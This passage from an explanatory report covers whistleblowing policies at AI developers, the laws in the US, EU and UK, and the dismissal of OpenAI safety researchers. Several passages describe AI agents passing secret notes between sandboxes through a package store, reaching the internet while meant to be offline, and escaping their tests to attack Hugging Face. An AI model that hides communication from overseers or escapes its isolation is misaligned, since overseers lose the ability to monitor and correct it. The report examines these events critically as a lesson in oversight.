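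OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could in principle hear an appeal. Its chair testified that the committee had formally requested delays twice, that its questions had held up models on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. But the policy gives an engineer no direct route to the committee, because the compliance team decides whether to escalate. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has dedicated staff to help the committee's part-time members with oversight, and without such staff the committee would depend heavily on what the company chooses to send it.

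Anthropic publishes a narrower commitment with stronger links to the board. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on these reports, including unsubstantiated ones, which is a valuable safeguard because managers can't keep a report from the board by rejecting it.

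Anthropic's published reporting policy is limited in scope. AIWI notes that it explicitly excludes misconduct unrelated to the scaling policy, which other, unpublished policies cover. An engineer who thinks the scaling policy is too weak also has no breach to report. Anthropic's review of its own compliance in 2024 illustrates the difference between a breach and a judgement about safety. The results, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its website, include one set of evaluations that finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anyone can establish that an evaluation was late, but whether the missing techniques hid a dangerous ability is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic judged the risk to be low.

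In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that lets employees inquire informally about a possible violation without accusing anyone. The company also shares its risk reports internally with few redactions, which gives critics specific claims to dispute. But a July revision narrowed access to the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

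The other large American developers publish less. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute rated nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, using evidence up to June 3.

| Developer | What is public | Who receives an AI safety concern | Published deadlines | Future of Life Institute score, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Full policy, January 2026 | Compliance team, directly or through the Integrity Line | Two business days and 30 days, for misconduct | 5.4 |
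| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its scaling policy, March 2026 | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | None found | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Channels listed in the code | None found | 5.6 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Planned: governance staff, Chief AI Officer, Director of Alignment and Risk | None found | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | Not public | None found | 1.0 |

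Google's score depends largely on its answers to the institute's survey, which outsiders can't check against its policy because they have never seen it. Meta's code of conduct mentions a whistleblower policy that the public can't access. Meta's planned arrangement for AI risks would let staff report anonymously, but every report would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer, creating a conflict of interest if the complaint was about pressure from that officer. xAI said in a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a non-public policy that applied only to its own employees. It did not answer the 2026 survey.

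Small differences between these scores mean little. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy provides for it. It also gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which AIWI could not find in the policy. OpenAI named the board as a possible recipient in its survey answers, which may explain the 10, but the policy's list of recipients doesn't include the board. If both scores are wrong, the errors cancel and OpenAI's average stays at 5.4. The clearest result is that all nine developers scored zero for measuring how well their channels work.

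### Do staff use them?

AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy, but it gives no percentage. AIWI and Coventry University have also designed an anonymous survey for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It covers what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns, and was still open in mid-2026. Respondents choose whether to take part and needn't name their employer, so the results should be more useful for identifying obstacles than for estimating how common they are or where they are worst.

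Research in other workplaces suggests that employees often stay silent for reasons other than fear of punishment. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 people who worked full time in fields such as consulting, finance and the media. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. They mentioned the fear of looking like a troublemaker, or of damaging a relationship, more often than they mentioned punishment. Many also thought that speaking up would change nothing, as Francis later found in the NHS. The sample is small and none of the interviewees ran a hazardous facility such as a reactor, but the study suggests that a ban on retaliation deals with only part of the problem, because it can't stop colleagues from disliking someone who speaks up.

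*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) describes unspoken rules that people bring to work, such as never going over the boss's head and never raising a problem without solid data or a solution. The second rule is particularly harmful where hazards are new, because the earliest signs of trouble rarely come with data or a solution. Staff can also become wary of speaking up because of events at work, and some at OpenAI may have done so when the company dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, whatever its reasons.

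Some advisers doubt that staff should use internal channels at all. AIWI warns that raising a concern internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research that found people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone can't show a higher risk, because it also depends on how many people report internally. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers go to their employer first, they would make up 95% of retaliation cases even if going outside were equally risky. Comparing the risks requires the share of internal reporters who suffer retaliation and the share of external reporters who do. Still, AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern seems sound, because a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable.

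The best-known evidence for internal channels comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). It uses more than a million reports by employees of American public companies, obtained from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other firms and supplies Anthropic's anonymous reporting tool. Companies whose staff used the hotline more tended to have fewer fines and lawsuits later. In an earlier summary for *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch reported that an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, a large but not extraordinary difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years.

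This is a correlation, and a well-run company might have both many hotline reports and few lawsuits without one causing the other. Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment or theft, so the findings apply more to misconduct than to technical disagreements. Still, the study is good evidence against the common assumption that a company with few hotline reports has few problems.

### Why the safer firm may have more reports

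In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson studied eight nursing units at two hospitals. Investigators had counted drug errors over about six months, partly from patients' charts and partly from what staff told them. The highest error rate was about ten times the lowest. Edmondson expected units with better teamwork to have fewer errors, but they had more. A researcher who didn't know the error rates then observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched their ranking by error rate. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably more willing to admit mistakes, rather than making more of them. She couldn't prove this with only eight units and no way to count the errors that everyone hid.

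Staff at a hypothetical AI developer, A, notice 100 hazards in a year and report 20, while staff at another, B, notice 60 and report 45. B's staff report 75% of the hazards they notice, leaving 15 unreported, while A's staff report only 20%, leaving 80 unreported. A director who sees only the reports will nonetheless think B is more than twice as dangerous as A.

Trends can mislead in the same way. If firm A improves so that its staff notice only 80 hazards and report half of them, its reports double from 20 to 40. A director who set a target of fewer reports would conclude that safety was getting worse, and managers could meet the target most easily by discouraging reporting.

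The difficulty is that nobody hands directors the number of hazards that staff noticed. They could estimate it with a method that biologists use to count fish. Auditors search a year of test notes and work messages at firm A, without looking at the channel's log, and find 25 hazards that somebody mentioned at the time. Five of the 25 also appear in the log. If the log contains a fifth of the auditors' hazards, it probably contains about a fifth of all the noticed hazards, so the 20 reports imply a total of about 100:

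20 × 25 ÷ 5 = 100

At firm B the auditors find 20 hazards, 15 of which are in the log, and 45 × 20 ÷ 15 gives 60.

The estimate assumes that auditors are no more likely to find a reported hazard than an unreported one. But an obvious hazard is likely to be both reported by staff and found by auditors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The estimate also leaves out hazards that nobody noticed and those that people noticed but never wrote down. Firm B's 60 could mean that its staff look less carefully. Directors should therefore read the reporting rate alongside a measure of how hard the company looks, such as how many test runs a person or a monitor examined.

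### The warning of May 2026

An internal channel starts working only once someone has a concern, but the most important early warning at OpenAI seems to have been lost before anyone became concerned.

Not For Private Gain dates the agents' improvised message board to May 12, 2026, and says that a team at OpenAI noticed it that month but nobody understood its significance. OpenAI's own account reflects somewhat worse on the company, because it says the team also noticed that agents were reaching the internet. Many of the agents were supposed to be offline, so this was easier to interpret than the notes, which may have been baffling. METR's review did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so it can't show what the team understood or whom they told.

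The warning could have been lost without anyone hiding anything. In May one team noticed something odd about a software store, in June the on-call staff received an alert about one evaluation, and in July the repair staff dealt with a crashed service. Rebuilding the store wiped the message board as a side effect, which removed the evidence and made the problem look solved to leaders who had never heard of the board. Each group could have acted reasonably given what it knew, although the June 27 advice to let the run continue is hard to defend even on that basis.

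A warning that has to pass through several people can be lost even if each of them usually passes it on. If there are four people and each passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the end about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Those who don't pass it on may be busy, on holiday, or sure that someone else already has.

Being in a group can also make people less likely to react. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, but when three sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. Each student seems to have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Engineers who see a strange log together may do the same, though it is much less obvious than smoke.

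OpenAI's policy on raising concerns would probably not have helped much. It encourages staff to discuss AI safety concerns in the normal course of work first, then use the formal channel if a concern needs more attention. That suits an engineer who has lost an argument, but not a team that is merely puzzled. OpenAI also lists the "unauthorized creation/use of alternative communication channels" as an example of staff misconduct. If an employee had set up a secret message board, a colleague's report of it should have been acknowledged within two business days and probably investigated, but a report that AI agents had set one up would have gone through a route with no deadlines.

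The team needed a log where staff could record something strange without having to argue that it was dangerous. An entry could have been two lines long, such as "Agents in separate sandboxes are exchanging notes through the package store. Cause unknown." Each entry would have needed a named owner and a deadline for an answer. Anyone who later handled an alert or crash involving the same systems would have had to search the log before restarting them. On June 27 or July 5, that search might have taken ten minutes. The staff who repaired the store should also have saved a copy of it as evidence before making repairs.

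Such a log can fill up, and nobody reads a log with hundreds of open entries. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If the team saw hundreds of oddities that spring, the message board may stand out only because of what happened later. A company can reduce the load by prioritising events that cross a boundary it has set, such as an agent reaching a network, or another agent, from which it was supposed to be isolated. Staff can recognise these events without knowing what the agents are doing, and can pause the run until somebody finds out.

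## When staff may take a safety concern outside the company

An employee whose report goes unanswered may decide to tell someone outside the company. Her employer may not punish her for this if the law treats her report as a protected disclosure. Laws differ, but nearly all set four conditions. She must belong to a group the law covers, such as employees. Her report must concern a subject on the law's list, such as a crime. She must take it to a recipient the law accepts, such as a regulator. And she must hold the belief the law requires, usually a reasonable belief that the report is accurate, even if it turns out to be wrong.

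Staff who fail any one condition lose the protection. An engineer who accurately reports a grave danger to a newspaper may be unprotected, while a colleague who reports a reasonable but mistaken suspicion to the right official is protected.

### Grave risks that break no law

The condition about subject matter causes the most trouble at AI developers, because most whistleblower laws protect reports that somebody has broken a law. Unlike a nuclear engineer who finds a cracked pipe, an engineer who thinks a model's monitoring is too weak for launch usually can't name a rule that has been broken, because no American statute sets a minimum standard for that monitoring.

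Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use the attack on Hugging Face as an example. Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen that agents might escape from their tests and had warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected her. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Private-sector workers have to rely on separate laws, each covering particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

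Protecting an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law lets officials hear from her without giving her a veto over a launch. Legislators can hardly regulate a danger that nobody outside the company knows about. One could object that an employee who calls a legal practice reckless is expressing an opinion, and that every launch leaves somebody unhappy. But the word "specific" would exclude many such complaints, including those based on a general dread of AI.

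### The agreements and the letter of 2024

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares in the company's profits that they had already earned. The agreement went well beyond ordinary confidentiality, because a former employee would have broken it even by using only public facts to argue that OpenAI launched its models too early.

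Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign the agreement and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After the press coverage, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and told former staff that it would not enforce the clauses. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. By then, the agreements had already kept people quiet without the company needing to enforce them.

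In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections concentrate on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. The letter asked AI companies to adopt four principles:

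1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risk, and don't retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise risks with those bodies or in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
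4. Don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company because it covers confidential information. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They did not say who decides that a process has failed, and an employee and her managers would probably disagree about that.

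The principles asked companies to make voluntary commitments. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, object that no one can enforce such commitments without a law behind them. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported on a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, alleging that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

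### California's SB 53

California passed the first American law with protections written for the staff of frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, forbids these companies from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain reports, or adopting a policy or contract that prevents such reports. The protection depends on four conditions, each fairly narrow.

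*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) explains that a covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. An engineer who finds notes from AI agents while repairing a crashed software store may not qualify, although people in roughly that position at OpenAI in 2026 had some of the earliest evidence.

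The law covers two kinds of concern. One is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The agents' escape at OpenAI matches the last two types, but the staff who noticed the early signs in May would have struggled to show reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale.

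The other subject is a violation of SB 53's own safety rules, which may prove more useful. Large developers must comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If a framework promises a test before every launch and the company skips it, an employee can report a breach of state law without estimating how many people might die. She needn't be a covered employee to report such a violation to a government agency, because California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to one. However, her protection depends on how precisely the company wrote its framework, since a promise to test "as appropriate" gives staff very little to report.

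SB 53 applies to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not include reports to newspapers or outside evaluators. An employee making a report under the law must have "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, where a good-faith belief is enough to make a report. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken, and give its officers and directors summaries every quarter. The statute excludes any officer or director whom the report accuses. The monthly updates give the most serious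 AI safety concerns a timetable, which OpenAI's own policy lacks, but an engineer whose concern falls short of a catastrophe or a violation does not get them.

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits the law with recognising that companies have to remind employees of their rights. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended extending the law's protections to contractors and former employees. Covering former employees would help people in Kokotajlo's position, who often speak only after they have left.

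### New York, Illinois and Congress

According to Sayidali and colleagues, most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and New York is the exception. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects workers in any industry who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity causing it is legal. It also covers former employees and individual contractors. Workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. They don't have to if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or they reasonably expect a supervisor to destroy evidence.

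Illinois offers similar protection to New York. Since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and staff need only a good-faith belief that the danger exists. Both states' protections come from general employment laws, separate from their newer statutes on frontier AI. These laws protect staff in New York and Chicago more broadly than California's specialised law protects the much larger number in and around San Francisco.

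A federal law could remove this difference. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect people who report a breach of federal law in the development or use of AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Staff could report to federal officials, Congress or their own managers. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as covering current and former employees and independent contractors. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force retaliation claims into private arbitration.

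Congress has not passed it. Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical language in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that the defence bill was still unfinished. If neither route succeeds before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill, though Democrats will then control both chambers.

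Other federal proposals could weaken the state protections by overriding state law, which is known as pre-emption. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House package that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote it, says the package would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The package would leave general consumer, privacy and civil rights statutes in place.

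SB 53's staff protections are in the state's Labor Code, but they apply only to frontier developers, so a court might not treat them as general law. New York's section 740 looks much safer because it covers employers generally, not just AI companies. Pre-emption could also weaken staff protections indirectly. If Congress cancelled California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks, employees could still lawfully report violations, but skipping a promised test would no longer count as one. Wiblin says a draft bill that Anthropic circulated would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, which would have this effect. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the pre-emption language.

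None of this is law yet. The original House draft also contained whistleblower protections, so staff in some states might gain from it overall. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act, the part of the package on catastrophic risk, to pre-empt only state laws that are less strict. Under that version, whether SB 53's protections survived would depend on how someone compared a narrow state law for employees with whatever Congress replaced it with.

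### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who learn through their work that an organisation has breached certain EU laws. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, job applicants, former staff, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. Since August 2026, the directive has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, under Article 87 of that act.

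A breach is still necessary, but the EU defines one broadly enough to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. The AI Act also requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include major threats to public health and safety. An engineer who thinks her company is launching a dangerous model without adequate safeguards can therefore argue that the launch is unlawful, which she could rarely do in the United States. The argument is harder to make about a model the company never releases, because most of the act's duties concern models on the EU market.

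The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She may go to a public authority without telling her employer. She may go to the press if an authority has failed to act in time, generally within three months, or if she has reasonable grounds to think the public faces an imminent or manifest danger.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions. The EU's whistleblower directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and few of the people who train frontier models work in those countries. An engineer employed in California can use the tool, but if her employer then dismisses her, she will probably have to rely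 on American law.

### The United Kingdom

British law is more important for frontier AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, now part of the Employment Rights Act 1996, covers a report if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and shows one of several kinds of wrongdoing. *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* lists these kinds, which include breaking the law and endangering health and safety. The Act can therefore cover a worker who thinks a launch will probably injure people, even if the launch is lawful. A contract is void insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure.

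British law gives AI workers no obvious outside body to report a safety concern to. Workers can report to their employer or to a "prescribed person", which is a regulator or other body on an official list of more than 90. *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* explains that a worker who reports to one of these bodies must reasonably believe that the matter falls within its remit and that the information is substantially true. Britain has no AI regulator. The Health and Safety Executive's remit includes risks to the public from people's work, which might cover an engineer's concern, but its inspectors know more about construction safety than about language models. The country's AI Security Institute has the expertise, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says the institute is not a regulator.

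The act also protects some reports to journalists or other outsiders. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in the circumstances. She must usually also have reported to the employer or a prescribed person first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or concealment. The law relaxes this last requirement for an "exceptionally serious" failure, which seems to fit a catastrophic AI risk, but a tribunal would decide whether it does only after she had made the report.

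The committee's report, published on November 18, 2026, lists insufficient protection for whistleblowers as one of ten gaps in British AI safety law. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* says former employees reported that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives discouraged staff from raising concerns. The committee wants protected channels for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reporting, and a new regulator with power to pause dangerous training. The regulator might help whistleblowers as much as the new channels would, because it would be an obvious place to send a report about AI.

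The UK government opened a consultation in October that could change whistleblowing law for every industry. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) reports that the government is asking whether the existing categories of wrongdoing cover AI risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, and whether the "substantially true" test deters people from approaching regulators. Dropping that test would help an AI engineer who reasonably suspects a danger after seeing one alarming log but cannot yet call it substantially true. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026) adds that employers with 50 or more staff might have to set up reporting procedures and follow up on disclosures. The consultation closes on January 8, 2027, and none of its proposals is law.

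### The rules side by side

| | Who | Subject | Recipients outside the company | Belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities | Reasonable cause |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Public bodies, usually after trying the employer | Reasonable belief |
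| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees | Breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Government agencies | Good faith |
| EU, directive and AI Act | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | Public authorities; the press in some cases | Reasonable grounds |
| UK, Employment Rights Act | Employees, agency workers and some contractors | Listed wrongdoing, including danger to health or safety | Prescribed persons; others in some cases | Reasonable belief, and for outsiders that it is substantially true |
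| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breach of federal law, security lapse, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal officials, Congress | Reasonable belief |

### An engineer, a contractor and a researcher

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests a model's hacking ability. She thinks criminals will use the model to shut down hospital computers, seriously harming about 30 patients. The company has run every test it promised and plans to launch it. Her managers have read her objection and disagree.

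SB 53 covers the California engineer's job, but probably not her concern about 30 patients, because the law's threshold is more than 50 people. If she reasonably feared a single attack that might injure 500 people, she could go to the attorney general even if she thought it fairly improbable, although the statute doesn't say how improbable a "material" risk can be. A colleague with the same evidence in the company's New York office could report the danger to the 30 patients to a public body, and her written objection would count as notifying the employer. In London, the danger to health would be a qualifying subject for a report, but she would still have to find a suitable recipient. In Dublin, she would argue that the company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk, and 30 patients might be too few for that. The proposed federal act would let the engineers in California and New York report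 to federal officials.

Now suppose the tester is a biologist hired for three months at a time to check whether models give dangerous advice about viruses. Developers often need outside specialists for such work. SB 53 does not protect him unless he can show that he is legally an employee, perhaps because the company controls his work so closely that it should have classified him as one. He would learn whether he qualifies only by going to court. New York covers individual contractors, and the EU directive counts cancelling a contract early as retaliation. In Britain, he is protected if he is an agency worker but may not be if he runs a real business of his own, though Withers reports that the government thinks certain self-employed people have a stronger case for protection than volunteers do.

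The company can also easily punish a contractor by not renewing his three-month contract, and this kind of punishment is hard to prove. Adding the word "contractor" to a law may therefore achieve little if the law doesn't cover a refusal to renew.

The third person is a researcher who tells an outside evaluator that her team has stopped reading certain alerts. She chooses the evaluator because its staff will understand the problem. Outside the company, California's SB 53 protects disclosures only to the attorney general or a federal authority, so it doesn't protect her if she tells a private evaluator such as METR, however serious the danger. New York and Illinois have the same gap. She would be better protected if she told a federal evaluator, provided her concern met the other conditions.

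Her company's permission matters more than these laws. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR, so a researcher who did so would not normally breach confidentiality. But permission doesn't make retaliation illegal, and the employer can withdraw it. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo offers less, since an employee who isn't on the company's approved list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo without OpenAI's involvement. British law addresses this problem by treating a disclosure to an outsider, if made under a procedure the employer has authorised, as a disclosure to the employer, which has to meet only the lower standard of belief. American legislators could copy this rule, so that an evaluator's access agreement would give some protection to staff who talk to the evaluator. The "Right to Warn" letter asked in 2024 for an independent organisation to be able to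 receive concerns, and the American laws still don't provide for one.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers want to keep trade secrets and unfixed security flaws out of staff disclosures for the same reasons they restrict outside reviewers. An employee may also be wrong, because she sees only part of a large project. The company can't always defend itself in public without revealing more. A disclosure about how a model helps with biological weapons could itself be dangerous.

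Most of these objections apply to publication and are weaker against a confidential report to an official. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing them on. A regulator could also learn what to ask for from a report such as "The monitor covered 80% of the test runs", which would be of almost no use to a rival.

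American trade secret law has the same gap that AI staff already face. Since 2016 a federal statute has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a grave but lawful danger can't rely on that immunity. SB 53 would stop her employer from enforcing a contract against her if she met its conditions, but the threat of a trade secrets claim might silence her before she found out whether she had met them. The EU directive treats a disclosure that meets its conditions as lawful under trade secret law.

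Public disclosure is a harder case because nobody can take back a published exploit. But a company may launch in eight days, and an attorney general's office may need longer than that to find someone who understands the report. The British and European approach seems better here than the American one. It expects most people to try an employer or an authority first, but still protects some who go public when the danger is urgent or the authorities have failed. It would not protect a researcher who posted a working attack just to win an argument with her manager. An employee who goes public can still leave out the code, the model's weights and the details of any unrepaired flaw, and she would be wise to have a lawyer read her statement first.

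## Retaliation and the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI

An employee who meets every condition for a protected disclosure must still show that her report was part of the reason her employer acted against her. Dismissal is the obvious form of retaliation, but a demotion or a bad appraisal can also count. Employers rarely admit to retaliation. They usually give another reason, such as poor performance, and the employee replies that this is a pretext, meaning a stated reason that hides the real one. A pretext can be a lie, or it can be a true fact that the employer would normally have ignored, such as the employee adding $10 to a taxi claim.

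Even a dismissal that a court would uphold can deter other staff from speaking up, because its effect on them depends on what they believe about it.

### How courts test the cause of a dismissal

Under the "but for" test, an employee has to show that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. American federal law applies this test to people who say their employer punished them for complaining about discrimination. The "contributing factor" test is easier for employees to pass, because the report need only have played some part in the dismissal. The employer can still win by proving that it would have dismissed her without the report.

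California uses the contributing factor test. Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's hardware stores. He alleged that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint in colours nobody had ordered, so that PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson reported this twice to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. A federal judge rejected his claim because he had not shown that this reason was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that state law doesn't require employees to prove pretext. An employee has to prove that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The employer then needs "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. SB 53 sets the same two burdens of proof.

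In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that employees suing under the federal law on reporting securities fraud don't have to prove that their employer had "retaliatory intent". A manager who likes an employee and regrets firing him can therefore still be retaliating. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for UBS, a bank, and had to certify that it was his independent view. He told his manager that traders were pressing him to slant it, and UBS dismissed him soon afterwards. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that he must prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, but in 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again, because the judge had let jurors find for Murray if his complaint "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision.

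The choice of test can decide a case. Suppose a judge finds that an engineer's report played some part in her dismissal, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. She loses under the "but for" test, because there is only a 40% chance that she would have kept her job without the report, but she wins under California's test, because 60% is well short of the clear and convincing evidence the company needs. An employee can have broken a rule and also be a victim of retaliation, which public arguments about dismissals tend to leave out.

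### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In 2026 they argued inside the company against new designs that might let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She also coined the word "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown in AI development.

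The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the dismissals. On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's investigation, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety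 Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to October 1.

The researchers say they were given different reasons. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. Wang said the reason given was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

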